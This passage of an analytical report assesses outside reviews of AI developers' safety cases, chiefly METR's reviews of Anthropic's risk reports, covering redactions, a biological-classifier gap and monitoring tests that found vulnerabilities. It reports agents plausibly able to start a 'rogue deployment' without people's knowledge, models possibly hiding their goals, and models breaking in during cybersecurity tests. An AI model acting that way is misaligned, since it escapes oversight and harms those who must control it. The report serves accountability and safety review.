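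Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. That same week, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This statement is closer to METR's view than the August report was, although Anthropic also had three more months of its own data by then.

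The same threshold may determine whether Anthropic must seek outside review of a significantly redacted report. A company that judges its models to be just below the threshold therefore also avoids a compulsory review of that judgement. In this case, Anthropic invited METR to conduct a review anyway.

The public can check little of what outside reviews have found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

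The redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding. Readers need the analysis to judge whether the speed-up will continue, but they have only METR's description of its own uncertainty. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report, which is roughly 100 pages long.

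### The chemical and biological chapter

SecureBio took on a pilot review of the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio's report describes an assessment in which outsiders see all the private data behind the company's judgement, get answers to follow-up questions and publish their conclusion about the risk.

Anthropic later discovered an 11-month gap in the biological weapons classifiers on its human feedback platforms, and retroactively changed its February verdict. METR's review of the February report had covered only automated research. But even a reviewer who compared the public and private versions of the biology chapter would probably have missed the gap, because Anthropic itself had not noticed it. Finding it would have required records of which safeguards had actually run.

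The company's investigation also left things for an outsider to check. The Next Web reports that Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan every message people sent during the period. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 transcripts, plus 30 chosen at random from the tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a few conversations could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses.

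This supports Anthropic's view that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, provided the scan caught the dangerous transcripts. A reviewer could test whether it did by planting known dangerous conversations among the rest and counting how many the model flagged. Rereading the 62 transcripts would not help, since they don't include any that the scan missed.

### Reviews of practices at several developers

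In its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR made its own assessment of the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March, rather than reviewing one developer's argument. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people's knowledge.

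In its pilot, METR tested the companies' internal models, examined private information, and surveyed 349 technical staff and managers about their use of AI tools, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Such an assessment can help reviewers of a safety case by revealing a danger that the developer left out, but it doesn't establish whether any one company's safeguards are adequate.

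Two shorter exercises tested monitoring systems directly. METR's *Updates* describes how a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, with results published in March 2026. That exercise and the supervised summer pilot by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI both found new vulnerabilities. Such findings can disprove a safety case's claim that monitoring is reliable, but neither exercise covered a whole safety case.

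METR also gave OpenAI recommendations on its safety experiments for gpt-oss, and in October 2025 it published details of the recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. METR reviewed the methods, and this kind of review can improve a safety case before the developer has the results.

### The reviews compared

| Subject and date of publication | What the reviewers had | Finding | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
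| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, test samples, staff interviews | Very low risk, but overconfident about hidden reasoning | METR could not publish the checklist answers |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Very low risk, but uncertain whether the model could hide its goals | Relied partly on the model's record after release |
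| Automated research in Anthropic's February report, May 2026 | Private materials, some from the previous review | Very low risk, but the report did not show it | Relied partly on the lack of public reports of automation |
| Agents inside four developers, May 2026 | Internal models with their reasoning, private information about use and monitoring | Agents plausibly able to start a minimal rogue deployment | Covered one month and did not review a developer's argument |
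| Misalignment in Anthropic's August report, October 2026 | The internal report only | Low risk, with questions about the methodology | No further evidence |
| OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | Code, documents and some staff, for three weeks | New vulnerabilities | Broad public summary only |
| Automated research in Anthropic's August report, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews, over 11 weeks | Low risk, but the warning threshold plausibly crossed | Most of the key evidence redacted |

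### Whether private access changed conclusions

Private evidence has changed METR's view of particular claims but has not yet led it to reject Anthropic's overall view of the risk. Material that was never in the public reports usually mattered more than the text redacted from them. In the Opus 4.6 review, for example, METR learned more from asking about the training scan than from reading the five redacted passages.

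The investigation of automated research is the best evidence that deep access can affect a conclusion. METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data. According to Mowshowitz, scores for unreleased models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Someone limited to public models could have suspected a speed-up but would have had weaker evidence.

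Preparing evidence for an outsider can also expose mistakes. In August 2026, a month after disclosing three break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR when it found a set that its search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these transcripts revealed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. The company then extended its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, but it might have missed it if it had not had to share transcripts with METR.

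### Whether reviews changed releases

METR's reviews came too late to delay the release of models Anthropic had already deployed. The pilot covered models in use since the summer, and customers had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks when METR finished its review. The two reviews of the August report appeared 97 and 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models in the section on automated research. A developer can use such late findings to improve its next report or add safeguards, but not to decide whether to release the model.

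The delay also made METR's decisions easier. METR would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model hadn't already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. It also accepted the February claim about automated research partly because of what had not happened since the release. A reviewer deciding whether to permit the release would have had neither piece of evidence, so METR's agreement after release doesn't show that it would have approved these models in advance.

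### How far the findings generalise

METR agreed in five reviews that the risk was low, but this is weak evidence of how often developers are right. Even if the five reports were a random sample of independent cases, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of five agreements if the true rate of disagreement were 45 per cent (0.55^5). The reports were not independent, because the same organisation reviewed the same developer each time, and several reports dealt with the same model or repeated earlier arguments.

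Anthropic also volunteered for these reviews. Developers with weaker arguments have more reason to avoid review, so the unpublished safety cases of Anthropic's rivals could be worse. METR specialises in what AI agents can do and whether they behave as intended, so its agreement on those subjects is weak evidence about the quality of a chapter on biological weapons.

The faults METR found are stronger evidence than its agreement, because one example shows that a kind of mistake happens. Even a developer that invites criticism has published a risk report with a miscounted survey answer and too little evidence for one of its main conclusions. Companies that no outsider has reviewed may well be making similar mistakes.
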